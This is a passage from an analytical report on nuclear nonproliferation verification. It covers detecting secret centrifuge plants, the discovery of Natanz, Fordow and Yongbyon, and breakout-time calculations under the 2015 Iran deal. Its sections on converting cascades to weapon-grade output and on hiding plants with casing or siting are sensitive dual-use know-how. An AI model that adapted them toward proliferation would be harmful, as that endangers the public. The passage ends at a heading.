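Here μ₀ is a physical constant, m is the magnetic strength of the motor and R is the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth. The motors in a plant are out of step, so their fields partly cancel and the total field grows only with the square root of the number of machines. A plant with ten times as many centrifuges is therefore detectable only about 1.5 times as far away.

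A sensor also has to distinguish the plant from natural background noise, most of which comes from lightning. Using measurements from Colorado and California, Habib estimated these detection ranges:

| Centrifuges | No metal casing | 10 mm aluminum casing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 650 m to 1.4 km | 40 to 100 m |
| 1,000 | 1 to 2.1 km | 70 to 150 m |
| 10,000 | 1.4 to 3.1 km | 100 to 220 m |

The article's summary gives a detection range of 0.5 to 3 kilometers for 1,000 machines, but the detailed results show that this range roughly covers plants of 100 to 10,000 machines. With a casing 50 mm thick, no plant in the calculation would be detectable beyond 10 meters. Burying a plant would hide it less than the casing does, because the field can pass through tens of meters of soil.

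The formula worked well when Habib tested it on the motor of a small computer fan at distances of up to 28 centimeters. That supports the basic physics, but not the assumptions about how centrifuge motors are designed. The noise estimates also leave out factories, power equipment and radio transmitters, which could make detection harder near a city. Habib concluded that long-range detection was impossible. The method might help inspectors choose among a few suspicious buildings if they could get close, but a builder could defeat it with a few centimeters of aluminum.

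### What satellites can and cannot show

Satellite photographs are more useful for studying a known site than for finding an unknown one. According to Habib, one-meter-resolution images of Pakistan's Kahuta plant show its production areas clearly enough for analysts to estimate the scale of enrichment. Images taken over time can also show new halls, support buildings and security fences. But photographs cannot show how many centrifuges are running inside or how highly they are enriching uranium.

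Centrifuge plants are also hard to find in satellite photographs, because the building can look like an ordinary factory and there is far more imagery than people can examine. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometers in detail each day, while one analyst can review roughly 100. At that rate, reviewing images of a million square kilometers once would take 10,000 analyst-days. Software can pick out simple objects such as aircraft and railcars, but Stanford HAI reports that no automated method can determine whether a site is making nuclear weapons.

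Thermal images record heat instead of visible light. In 2023 the British company Satellite Vu launched HotSat-1, the first commercial satellite to take high-resolution thermal images. A Stanford team combined such images with ordinary photographs and other public information, and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor had probably restarted.

That result does not apply to centrifuges. A reactor that produces plutonium for weapons gives off many megawatts of heat, while Habib's example plant uses 0.2 megawatts. A better sensor may measure the smaller amount of heat, but ordinary buildings can give off as much, so analysts would still need another reason to suspect the plant. Thermal images may be more useful at a known enrichment site, where a change in the heat from cooling equipment could suggest that operators have started or stopped the plant.

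### From a lead to a location

At a known site, an inspector with a detector could now check the enrichment of the gas, and analysis of a single particle could produce evidence against a government's account of past work. The CIA's analysts could do neither in the Urals, where they studied diffusion plants from outside, using photographs and estimates of electric power.

Inspectors still depended largely on outside information to find unknown sites. In Iraq, foreign governments told the first inspection team to look at Tarmiya and at particular places within Tuwaitha. They directed the second team to hidden electromagnetic equipment and the sixth to documents on the weapons program. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council and the Board that the agency needed all available information about suspicious locations, including from governments. In North Korea, the IAEA used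 such help within an ordinary safeguards agreement. The United States provided satellite images of two apparent waste sites near the declared plutonium plant, and Blix used the agency's existing powers to demand a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Security Council.

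## 2002–2010: how secret centrifuge plants were found

Three secret centrifuge plants became public between 2002 and 2010: Natanz and Fordow in Iran, and a hall at Yongbyon in North Korea. IAEA inspectors found none of them by searching. They apparently heard about Natanz from American intelligence, about Fordow from the Iranian government, and about the Yongbyon hall from an American scientist whom North Korea had invited to see it. Swipe samples later helped to discredit Iran's account of its past work.

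### Natanz

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington. Its spokesman described two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, that Iran was building through front companies (Gerami and Goldschmidt, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, 2012).

In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), the analyst Jeffrey Lewis disputes the credit the NCRI often gets for discovering the site. He relies on a December 2002 report by the trade journalist Mark Hibbs, in which unnamed Western officials said that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on reconnaissance images supported by information on purchases. In mid-2002, before the press conference, the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates,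 and a few staff in Vienna began studying commercial satellite photographs of the site.

Photographs could show the two enormous pits that Iran was digging at Natanz for underground halls, but their purpose was harder to see. The NCRI called the site a fuel production plant. According to *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007), the first person to publicly identify it as a centrifuge plant was Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, in December 2002. Lewis suspects that someone had leaked American intelligence to the NCRI. He also cites a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, which says that the United States had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the Khan network. If so, the United States may have had an informant before it had evidence from purchases or images.

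The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran about the site in September 2002 and planned to visit in October, but did not get there until February 21, 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of several reports with that title, describes two plants, neither of which was running. The pilot plant had more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in place, and Iran was still building a commercial plant for over 50,000 machines. Habib's example plant used about 200 watts per centrifuge. At that rate, the pilot plant would need roughly 0.2 megawatts and the commercial one roughly 10, though Natanz used an older type of machine.

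Iran had started building at Natanz in 2001, about a year before the press conference. Building in secret did not in itself break Iran's safeguards agreement, which at the time required notice only 180 days before uranium entered a new plant. Iran fed uranium into the first centrifuge on June 25, 2003, so it would have had to report the pilot plant by late December 2002, only four months after the press conference. The press conference mattered more because it started an inquiry that soon reached a workshop in Tehran.

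### Kalaye Electric

Kalaye Electric was a small complex that had passed as a watch factory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. Iran moved its centrifuge research there in 1995, first fed uranium hexafluoride into a centrifuge in 1999, and had tested up to 19 centrifuges with the gas by 2002. Nineteen centrifuges would use about 4 kilowatts, as much as two electric kettles, which is too little to give them away to anyone measuring the site's power use from outside.

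In February 2003, IAEA officials asked Iran about public reports of enrichment at the Kalaye workshop. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but said it had never tested a centrifuge with uranium anywhere. The inspectors asked to take swipe samples. Iran could refuse because its safeguards agreement did not count a parts workshop as a nuclear facility and it had not accepted the Additional Protocol. In March it kept one building closed, claiming no keys were available. Inspectors saw the whole site in May but could not take samples until August, and by then Iran had renovated part of it.

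IAEA inspectors took swipe samples at the Natanz pilot plant, as the agency normally does before uranium enters a new facility. The IAEA reported in August 2003 that the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran had to admit either that it had enriched uranium to a high level or that the particles had come in on foreign equipment, which would contradict its claim that the program was its own work. Iran said the contamination came from imported parts.

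The agency's centrifuge experts had also questioned Iran's account on technical grounds. The rest of it gave way over the next few months.

| Iran's first account | Evidence against it | Iran's revised account |
|---|---|---|
| The program began in 1997 and used published information | The machines matched an early European design | It began in 1985, and a foreign intermediary supplied drawings around 1987 |
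| Iran had never tested a centrifuge with uranium | Experts judged that the machines could not have reached this level without such tests; Kalaye swipes contained LEU and HEU | It had carried out tests in 1999 and 2002, reaching 1.2% uranium-235 |
| 1.9 kg of missing hexafluoride had leaked from its cylinders | Experts did not accept that Iran had developed its machines without using the gas | Iran had used it in the Kalaye tests |

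Iran made the last two admissions in a letter of October 21, 2003, and in meetings shortly afterward. Earlier that month its officials had said that the Kalaye centrifuges were scrap, but the IAEA's November 2003 report records that Iran had stored them elsewhere in Tehran. Iran showed them to inspectors at the end of October. The missing gas contained about 1.3 kg of uranium, far less than the 6 tonnes needed for a significant quantity.

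The samples did not prove that Iran had made HEU, and they mostly supported Iran's account that it had arrived on imported parts. The IAEA's November 2004 report, which drew on about 300 samples, described mainly LEU on parts made in Iran and both LEU and HEU on imported ones. Samples from the imported parts and from Kalaye included particles enriched to about 70%, but practically no depleted uranium, which enrichment on site should have left behind. Particles of about 36% uranium-235, found mostly in a single room at Kalaye, were harder to explain. The agency did not rule out undeclared enrichment or undeclared imports, and it complained that the renovation had prevented inspectors from seeing and sampling the equipment in place.

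### Fordow

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. The plant, Fordow, lies inside a mountain near the city of Qom. On September 25, the American, British and French leaders announced its location and said they had been watching it. A senior American official told reporters that Iran had written to the agency only because it knew the plant had been discovered. Common Dreams (2009), a news site that published skeptical coverage of the American case, replied that American intelligence did not know why Iran had written.

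Iran planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges, which would use around 0.6 megawatts, but had installed none when inspectors visited in late October. It said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant, but satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Iran had promised in 2003 to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them, then announced in 2007 that it was returning to the 180-day rule. The IAEA did not accept that a state could change the terms on its own.

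The first clue to this site is even less certain than the first clue to Natanz. According to Common Dreams (2012), the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, the main group in the NCRI, named the site at a press conference in December 2005, well before Iran chose it for enrichment. Satellite images could show the digging but not its purpose, and the three governments gave few details of how they had learned what the site was for.

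They also argued that Fordow was too small for civilian use. Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report on Iran* quotes IAEA figures for Natanz that we can use to estimate Fordow's likely output. Between November 2008 and October 2009, Natanz turned 10,395 kg of uranium hexafluoride into 924 kg of low-enriched product, with 3,936 machines running at the end of the period. If the product was 3.5% uranium-235, Natanz did about 2,100 SWU of work, or roughly half a SWU per machine per year. At that rate, Fordow could do about 1,500 SWU a year, less than 2% of what one power reactor needs.

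Starting from natural uranium, Fordow would have taken about three and a half years to produce a significant quantity of HEU. But Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard (2004), in *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors*, point out that a secret plant needs only a fifth of the capacity if it is fed with diverted LEU. At Fordow, that would have cut the time to eight or nine months. Natanz had already produced 1,763 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, containing about 42 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors there would probably have noticed the diversion, but they would not have known where the material had gone.

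### Yongbyon

American suspicions about North Korea started with its purchases. In a November 2002 paper summarized by the Congressional Research Service (2003), the CIA said that North Korea had begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge equipment in 2001 and had recently started building a plant. This suspicion did not lead to a publicly identified site. As late as July 2008, according to Wood and colleagues, there were reports of highly enriched uranium traces on North Korean documents but no evidence of a plant.

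For years North Korea denied having an enrichment program, then announced one in 2009. On November 12, 2010, it took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to a building at Yongbyon where workers had once made reactor fuel. In *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) reports seeing 2,000 recently completed centrifuges. His hosts said they had begun the work in April 2009 and that the plant was already producing LEU, a claim he could not check.

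Hecker had long believed that North Korea was enriching uranium, but Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* quotes him as having expected only a "couple of dozen" machines. One official reminded him that no one had believed North Korea's announcement in 2009, "including you, Dr. Hecker". He had been to Yongbyon three times before, most recently in February 2008, and satellites had photographed the building for years. His slides, *Return trip to North Korea* (Hecker 2010), include a commercial satellite image taken eight days before the visit. Even with the images and the announcement, he did not expect what he found inside.

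At 200 watts each, 2,000 centrifuges would use about 0.4 megawatts. If they performed like the P-2 machines in Habib's calculation, they could make about 50 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. North Korea had put them in an existing building, at a site where industrial activity was normal, rather than underground. This hid the plant better than burial had hidden Natanz or Fordow.

Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea's Mixed Messages* (2010) argues that North Korea put the plant at Yongbyon to show it off, and notes that the site also had a new guest house. Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, had learned of the plant on a visit earlier that month, and foreign ministry officials seemed surprised that anyone had told him, which slightly complicates that argument. Either way, the North Koreans revealed the plant themselves. The speed of the work suggests that they had built and tested centrifuges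 somewhere else first, and analysts later turned their attention to a site at Kangson.

### Which clues came first

The table compares these cases with Pakistan, Iraq and Libya. Power is for the planned plant, at 200 watts per machine. The last column gives the earliest publicly known clue to each program.

| Case | Centrifuges when found | Approximate power | Start to disclosure | Plant enriching uranium? | First known clue |
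|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1978 | Unknown; thousands planned | About 1 MW | 2 years | No | Purchases |
| Iraq, 1991 | A few test machines | Unknown | 4 years | No | Purchases |
| Libya, 2003 | Small test groups; 10,000 ordered | 2 MW | About 16 years | No | People |
| Natanz, 2002 | About 100 casings six months later; over 50,000 planned | 10 MW | 17 years; 1 for the plant | No | Images and purchases |
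| Fordow, 2009 | None; about 3,000 planned | 0.6 MW | 2 to 3 years | No | Not public |
| Yongbyon, 2010 | 2,000 | 0.4 MW | 9 years; 1.5 for the hall | Yes, according to North Korea | Purchases |

Purchases provided the first clue in three cases, and purchases and images together did so in a fourth. In Libya, the first clue came from informants. Samples, heat and power supply did not provide the first clue in any case.

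Purchases revealed as little about a plant's location in North Korea as they had in Iraq. The CIA had known about the North Korean orders for eight years before Hecker's visit. Images seem to have helped most at Natanz and Fordow, where Iran was digging on a large scale and analysts already had reasons to watch it.

The six cases are also not fully independent. Khan's network links all of them except Iraq, so intelligence on the network could expose several programs. Wood and colleagues report that Iraq turned down Khan's offer because it feared a trap, but Iraq also had foreign help. Since every state in the table sought help abroad, the table is weak evidence about the chances of finding a small, unassisted program like those Kemp describes.

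### Plants that nobody found

The table can include a secret plant only if someone has found it. It would look the same if six more plants had stayed hidden, so the fact that every secret plant in it was found doesn't show what share of secret plants are discovered.

The missing cases also make plants seem to stay secret for less time than they do. Suppose several states start secret plants in the same year, and outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of finding each plant every year. The average plant will stay hidden for ten years. After a decade, about a third will still be secret, and those already found will have stayed hidden for less than five years on average. An analyst who studied only the discovered plants would underestimate the average time by about half.

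The Soviet and Chinese centrifuge programs, which are not in the table, were also discovered late. Both states already had nuclear weapons and let in no inspectors, so they are an imperfect guide to what Iran or Libya could have hidden, but they show that a well-funded intelligence service can miss a large program.

Comparing independent searches can help estimate how much observers miss. If two groups search separately and keep finding the same sites, there are probably few others. Natanz looks like an example, since both American intelligence and the NCRI identified it, but if Lewis is right about the leak, the two identifications came from the same source and were not independent.

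Public tips were unreliable, too. In 2003 the IAEA followed up reports of enrichment at three other Iranian locations. At Kolahdouz inspectors saw no sign of enrichment, and at Ramandeh they found mainly agricultural research. The third, Lashkar Ab'ad, appeared on their first visit to be a laser laboratory with no direct connection to enrichment. Iran later admitted that the site had been a pilot plant for laser enrichment and that it had removed the equipment before letting inspectors in.

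The count of first clues probably overstates the role of purchases and understates that of human sources, because export cases leave court records and shipping documents, while an intelligence service may protect an informant for decades. Services also have an interest in claiming early knowledge. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, said in 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to think Iran had surprised American intelligence. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had similarly credited intelligence in 2003 for what the IAEA was finding in Iran, according to Bellona. Hibbs's report supports them on Natanz, but its information came from officials of the same governments.

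### Whether discovery came in time

The table's enrichment column is its most encouraging evidence for detection. In five of the six cases, the production plant had not started operating when the program became public, so governments had time to negotiate, impose sanctions or cut off supplies. Hiding a plant also hurt Iran badly, since its false statements of 2003 damaged its credibility long after inspectors had access to Natanz.

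The preface to the report by Gilinsky and colleagues draws the opposite conclusion. It rejects the assumption that inspectors would notice a secret plant during construction, on the grounds that the North Korean and Libyan programs escaped IAEA monitoring entirely and other countries' experiments came out only years later. It also warns that a state could spread centrifuges over several small sites, which was not practical with gaseous diffusion.

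Discovery did not undo what a state had already learned. Iran had 17 years to obtain drawings, test machines and train engineers before Natanz became public, and by October 2009 it had installed 8,692 centrifuges there while inspectors monitored the site. Pakistan's program continued after it was exposed and produced a bomb. North Korea revealed its centrifuge hall only after the machines were in place.

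Separating research from construction makes the two views easier to reconcile. Outsiders learned of Natanz and Fordow within about three years of the start of construction, before either plant could produce anything. Research in Iran and Libya stayed hidden for 16 or 17 years because it took only a workshop and a few dozen machines. Finding a plant under construction can prevent secret use of that plant, but a state that has finished the research can build another, as Iran did at Fordow.

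## 2006–2018: breakout time at declared plants

By the time Natanz began enriching uranium in quantity, everyone knew where it was. Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003, resumed in January 2006 and began testing its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, that April. IAEA inspectors could visit the plant, measure the gas and check the cylinders. Governments now worried that Iran might expel the inspectors and use the same machines to make HEU before anyone could respond. (The operator of a data center can likewise give its chips a new task without changing the building.)

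Analysts call such a dash for a bomb "breakout". Breakout time is how long a state would need to make one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium once it decides to. An early public warning came in February 2009, according to a KTVZ timeline, when the Institute for Science and International Security reported that Iran had reached "nuclear weapons breakout capability", because it had enough LEU to make one weapon's worth of HEU.

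### How quickly a cascade can change purpose

Diffusion plants offered some protection against breakout because their cascades took a long time to fill and settle at a new enrichment level. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics*, a training manual for IAEA inspectors (Whitaker, 2019), puts this delay at 10 to 40 days for gaseous diffusion and about one hour for centrifuges.

The difference comes mainly from the amount of uranium inside the machines. By Whitaker's figures, a diffusion plant holds 0.1 to 0.3 kg of uranium per SWU of annual capacity, while a centrifuge plant holds half a gram. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would hold 500 to 1,500 kg if it used diffusion and about 2.5 kg if it used centrifuges.

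A whole cascade probably needs more than one hour to settle after it switches to enriched feed. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, simulated an early centrifuge of the type Iran used. A single machine settled about an hour after its feed changed, but a cascade of 164 machines took 24 to 48 hours. Even that delay adds very little to the total time needed to make a bomb's worth of HEU.

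The last large diffusion plants closed in France in 2012 and in the United States in 2013. Since then, all commercial enrichment plants have used centrifuges, which give inspectors almost none of this delay.

### Re-feeding the product or reconnecting the cascades

An operator whose plant makes reactor fuel can go on to weapons grade in two main ways. It can feed the enriched product back through the existing cascades, a method analysts call batch recycling. Or it can connect some of the cascades in series to form one longer cascade. Wood and colleagues estimate that changing the pipework for this could take several weeks or months before any HEU production began.

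Glaser simulated a year of production for both methods, assuming that each machine did 2.5 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Plant capacity (SWU a year) | HEU from re-feeding (kg a year) | HEU from reconnecting (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 15,000 | about 40 | 88.5 |
| LEU at 3.5% | 5,000 | 105 to 110 | 88.5 |

Re-feeding is very wasteful when the operator starts from natural uranium. It needs 33 tonnes for each kilogram of HEU, compared with 280 kg for reconnected cascades, because most of the plant's work goes into enriching uranium that it later discards. If the operator starts from a stock of LEU instead, the plant has already done that work. The operator can then accept the loss of partly enriched uranium, and re-feeding becomes slightly faster than reconnecting, with no delay for new pipes.

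But re-feeding uses 90 kg of LEU per kilogram of HEU, while reconnected cascades use 32 kg. One significant quantity requires about 2,500 kg of uranium as LEU with re-feeding and 890 kg with reconnected cascades. A tight limit on the LEU stock therefore rules out re-feeding, the faster method, first.

Glaser considered breakout from natural uranium the less credible scenario, because a state could first do most of the enrichment under inspection while making reactor fuel. He recommended keeping stocks of enriched uranium hexafluoride as small as possible. Wood and colleagues suggested storing enriched uranium away from the plant as an oxide, which an operator would have to convert back into hexafluoride before enriching it further. They added that this would help only with small plants, because a state with a large plant could break out quickly even from natural uranium.

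### The arithmetic of breakout time

The basic estimate is a division:

breakout time = separative work still needed ÷ separative work the plant can do in a year

Suppose an operator enriches LEU from 3.67% to 90% and leaves tails at the natural level of 0.711%. Making 1 kg of product takes 30.2 kg of LEU and leaves 29.2 kg of tails. The value function gives 1.8 for the product, 142.1 for the tails and 91.4 for the feed, so the work is 1.8 + 142.1 − 91.4, or about 52 SWU. A significant quantity is 27.8 kg at 90%, which takes about 1,460 SWU.

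The table repeats the calculation for other starting materials and a plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year. The first row uses the earlier figure for natural uranium, with tails at 0.3%.

| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | Work still needed (SWU) | Share of work already done | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 6,060 | 5,360 | none | 13 months |
| 3.67% | 838 | 1,460 | 73% | 3.5 months |
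| 20% | 129 | 430 | 92% | 32 days |
| 60% | 42 | 114 | 98% | 8 days |

Enriching natural uranium to 20% multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 35, and going from 20% to 90%, or weapons grade, multiplies it by another 36. The two steps need roughly the same number of stages, but the second processes far less uranium. In the earlier example of a thousand atoms, seven of them uranium-235, an operator has to remove 965 of the others to reach 20% and only 27 more to get close to 90%.

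These times exclude breakdowns, losses and any time spent preparing the plant. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* gives estimates for 60% material that imply 96 SWU per weapon, close to the figure in the table. It calls its result a theoretical minimum and notes that the operator would still have to convert the HEU from a gas compound into metal.

The starting material also determines how often inspectors need to check. Inspectors who visited monthly would probably detect a breakout from natural uranium or 3.67% material months before it was complete, but they could miss an entire breakout from 60% material.

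### The 2015 deal with Iran

In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It took effect in January 2016. The negotiators aimed for a breakout time of at least one year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, later wrote that a year was meant to leave enough time for an international response.

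EEAS's *Annex I*, the EU diplomatic service's copy of the deal's nuclear terms, restricts both quantities used to calculate breakout time. It limits the plant's capacity by capping the number of centrifuges, and it caps the enrichment level and size of the uranium stockpile so that most of the work of enriching to weapons grade remains to be done.

| Term | Years | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium, in their existing cascades | 10 | Limits capacity and forbids reconnecting |
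| Enrichment no higher than 3.67% | 15 | Keeps the hardest-to-replace head start, 20% or 60% material, out of the stock |
| No more than 300 kg of enriched hexafluoride | 15 | Leaves too little LEU for one bomb |
| No enrichment at Fordow | 15 | Keeps production at one site, Natanz |
| Electronic monitoring and daily access at Natanz | 15 | Shortens the time to notice a change |
| Surveillance of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 | Makes a secret plant harder to equip |
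| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 | Makes a secret plant harder to feed |

The IR-1 is Iran's version of the early design that Glaser simulated. The 300 kg of hexafluoride contains about 203 kg of uranium, roughly a quarter of the 838 kg in the table above. If Iran had used all of it and made up the rest from natural uranium, producing one significant quantity would have taken about 4,400 SWU. 5,060 machines would take a year to do that at about 0.87 SWU per machine per year.

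The stock limit contributed much less to this result than the cap on machines did. Without any LEU, the same machines would have needed about 15 months instead of 12. But if Iran had been allowed to accumulate 838 kg of LEU, the time would have dropped to about four months. The deal needed both limits because, without the stock limit, Iran could have made up for a shortage of machines by stockpiling LEU.

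Iran also had to remove its other centrifuges and their pipework from the Natanz halls and store them at the site under continuous IAEA monitoring. It could take IR-1 machines out of storage only to replace ones that had failed. Reinstalling thousands of machines would have shortened a breakout, but inspectors would have had a chance to see the work begin.

The IAEA installed an Online Enrichment Monitor on pipes at Natanz to check the enrichment level. The monitor calculates enrichment from the amount of uranium-235 in the gas, measured by a gamma-ray detector, and the total amount of uranium, determined from pressure and temperature. The agency still used laboratory samples because they are more precise, but results can take three weeks or longer, mostly because inspectors have to ship the samples to Austria. A three-week delay is tolerable if breakout takes a year, but breakout from 60%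 material takes less than three weeks.

The monitor measures only gas passing through the pipes it is attached to. Electronic seals, cameras and inspectors therefore had to cover other equipment and the stored machines. The 2013 interim agreement had already given inspectors daily access to Natanz and Fordow and controlled visits to centrifuge workshops, according to the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*. After the JCPOA took effect, remote surveillance systems sent the IAEA 25% more images and data each day.

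Monitoring the manufacture of centrifuges addressed an older weakness, which was that Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement had allowed it to make centrifuge parts at Kalaye Electric without giving inspectors a right to enter. The JCPOA required Iran to list every rotor tube (the spinning cylinder) and bellows (a flexible joint between sections of a rotor), declare the machines that make them, and let the IAEA monitor those machines continuously. Inspectors could compare the number of parts made with the number installed, stored or broken. A gap would suggest that Iran was equipping another plant, even if nobody knew where it was. This check would have missed parts from a workshop that Iran had never declared.

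### Estimates before, during and after the deal

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the 2013 interim agreement. Iran was then running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 20%, nearly enough for a bomb. In April 2015, after Iran had diluted or converted that material, President Obama still put the breakout time at two to three months "by our intelligence estimates" (interview transcribed by WFDD).

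| Date | Published estimate |
|---|---|
| 2013, before the interim agreement | 2 to 3 months |
| April 2015 | 2 to 3 months |
| 2016 to 2018, under the JCPOA | about 12 months |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months |
| March 2022 | as little as 1 week |
| 2023 | about 12 days |
| May 2025 | probably less than 1 week |

The simple division gives results close to several of these figures. At 0.87 SWU per machine, 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges would need about two months to turn 3.67% material into a significant quantity of HEU, which matches the low end of Obama's range. In June 2020, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits, Iran had more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%. The same calculation gives a little over three months, at the low end of the range for that date.

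The division matches the 2013 estimate less closely. Starting from 20% material, 10,000 machines could in theory have finished in under three weeks. The gap may be partly because the stock was slightly less than a bomb's worth. Official estimates can also allow time for preparing the cascades, machine failures and losses, but the published figures do not show how much time each adds.

Later estimates depend heavily on Iran's more highly enriched stock. The one-week figure for 2022 came from a State Department official, and the 2025 estimate came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, gave the 12-day figure in 2023 and compared it with 12 months in 2018, as Hansler reported for CNN. To break out in a week, a plant needs a capacity of about 6,000 SWU a year if it starts from 60% material, but about 76,000 if it starts from 3.67%. Most of the drop from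 a year to a week could therefore have happened without a large increase in capacity.

### Whether breakout time measures the right thing

The Arms Control Association warns in its report that people often mistake breakout time for the time needed to build a bomb. A state also has to turn the HEU into metal, build an explosive device and fit it to a missile or aircraft. In 2015 American intelligence estimated that Iran would need a year to make a weapon, not counting the time to produce the HEU. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, said Iran would need "several months" to make a weapon but did not explain his assumptions. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 gave six months for the material and two years for a bomb.

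The American estimate assumed that Iran could produce HEU and work on the weapon at the same time. Cutting breakout time from a year to a week would therefore not bring the first bomb any closer if the weapon work still took a year. But it would leave much less time to stop the program at the declared plant, where inspectors can count centrifuges and measure stocks. Weapon work is easier to hide and its progress is harder to measure, and governments might not be able to find the HEU once it had left the plant.

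The JCPOA also covered weapon building, barring Iran from working with uranium metal for 15 years and from activities such as computer modeling of nuclear explosions. But inspectors have no easy way, comparable to counting centrifuges, to check whether anyone is running a prohibited model.

A single untested bomb would also have limited military value, so a government might wait until it could make several. The Arms Control Association argues that waiting would lengthen the process and make detection more likely. The argument was strong when Iran had little enriched uranium. It is weaker for a state with a large stock of 60% material, because a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year could use it to make enough HEU for three bombs in less than a month.

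#### Assumptions about the machines

Estimates of breakout time can differ widely because analysts disagree about how well the centrifuges work. With the 5,060 machines allowed under the JCPOA, breakout would have taken about four months if each machine did 2.5 SWU a year, as Glaser assumed. It would have taken 21 months at about half a SWU a year, roughly the rate at Natanz in 2008 and 2009, based on IAEA figures. That rate probably understates what the machines could do, because Iran was still adding more during that period.

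By 2015 analysts had years of IAEA reports on the IR-1, and the *New York Times* reported that the United States had its own cascade of these machines to test its estimates. A fivefold error in the IR-1's assumed performance was therefore unlikely. Iran's newer centrifuges had a much shorter public record, which made estimates after 2018 less certain. An error in assumed performance matters less when comparing two plans that use the same machines, because it changes both breakout times by about the same proportion. It matters much more if governments treat a particular number of months as the time they have to act.

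#### Secret plants

American estimates of breakout time assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that inspectors would almost certainly detect an attempt to make HEU at a known plant. A one-year breakout time at Natanz could therefore reassure governments about the route Iran was less likely to take.

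A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that breakout time was "a useful metric to help quantify" negotiating goals. The official added that it had helped to explain and sell the deal and had become "an important political yardstick". State Department officials did not claim that it covered every route. Negotiators could calculate how the number of centrifuges and the quantity of LEU each affected breakout time, then trade one against the other. They could not easily do the same for a plant whose existence and size were unknown.

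The deal's limits also made secret plants less useful. With a stock limit of 300 kg, Iran did not have enough LEU to divert to a hidden plant for even one bomb, so it would also have had to obtain tonnes of natural uranium without alerting the inspectors monitoring its ore concentrate. Surveillance of rotor parts was another obstacle.

The JCPOA set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes over access to suspicious sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days, the parties to the deal had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three more to do it. At Kalaye Electric in 2003, inspectors had waited about six months for permission to take samples. The 24-day limit still left time to remove equipment, and inspectors still needed information pointing them to the site.

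#### Intentions and expiry dates

Breakout time measures what a state could do and is little evidence of whether it wants a bomb. Iran's breakout time fell sharply between 2019 and 2020, but the State Department judged in 2020 that Iran was not designing or developing a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association warns that a short breakout time can create pressure for a military strike, which might persuade the targeted government to seek the weapons the strike was meant to prevent. Supporters of technical limits can reply that governments may misjudge a state's intentions, or those intentions may change, and that a longer breakout time gives other states more time to find out.

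The limits also had expiry dates. In the 2015 interview (also reported by BTPM, 2015), Obama said that by years 13 to 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges and a breakout time "almost down to zero". Critics cited this as a weakness of the deal. The State Department replied that he had been describing a future without a deal (The Times of Israel, *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment*, 2015). With the 300 kg stock limit still in force, even a one-month breakout would have required about 53,000 SWU a year, more than ten times the capacity the deal allowed in its first decade.

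The Bipartisan Policy Center raised the related objection that Iran could start building advanced centrifuges from year eight and would have a "surge capacity" once the early limits ended. The annex reduced this risk by allowing only 200 machines a year of each of two types and requiring Iran to leave out the rotors until after year ten, but it did not prevent Iran from having more powerful machines in the years after that.

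After the deal broke down, Iran's engineers learned to run more advanced centrifuges. Iran could dilute its enriched uranium and put the machines back in storage, but its engineers would keep that knowledge. State Department officials said that, for this reason, a return to the JCPOA's limits would have lengthened Iran's breakout time but left it below a year. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* similarly warned that restoring the one-year margin could become difficult or impossible.

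## 1973–2026: laser enrichment

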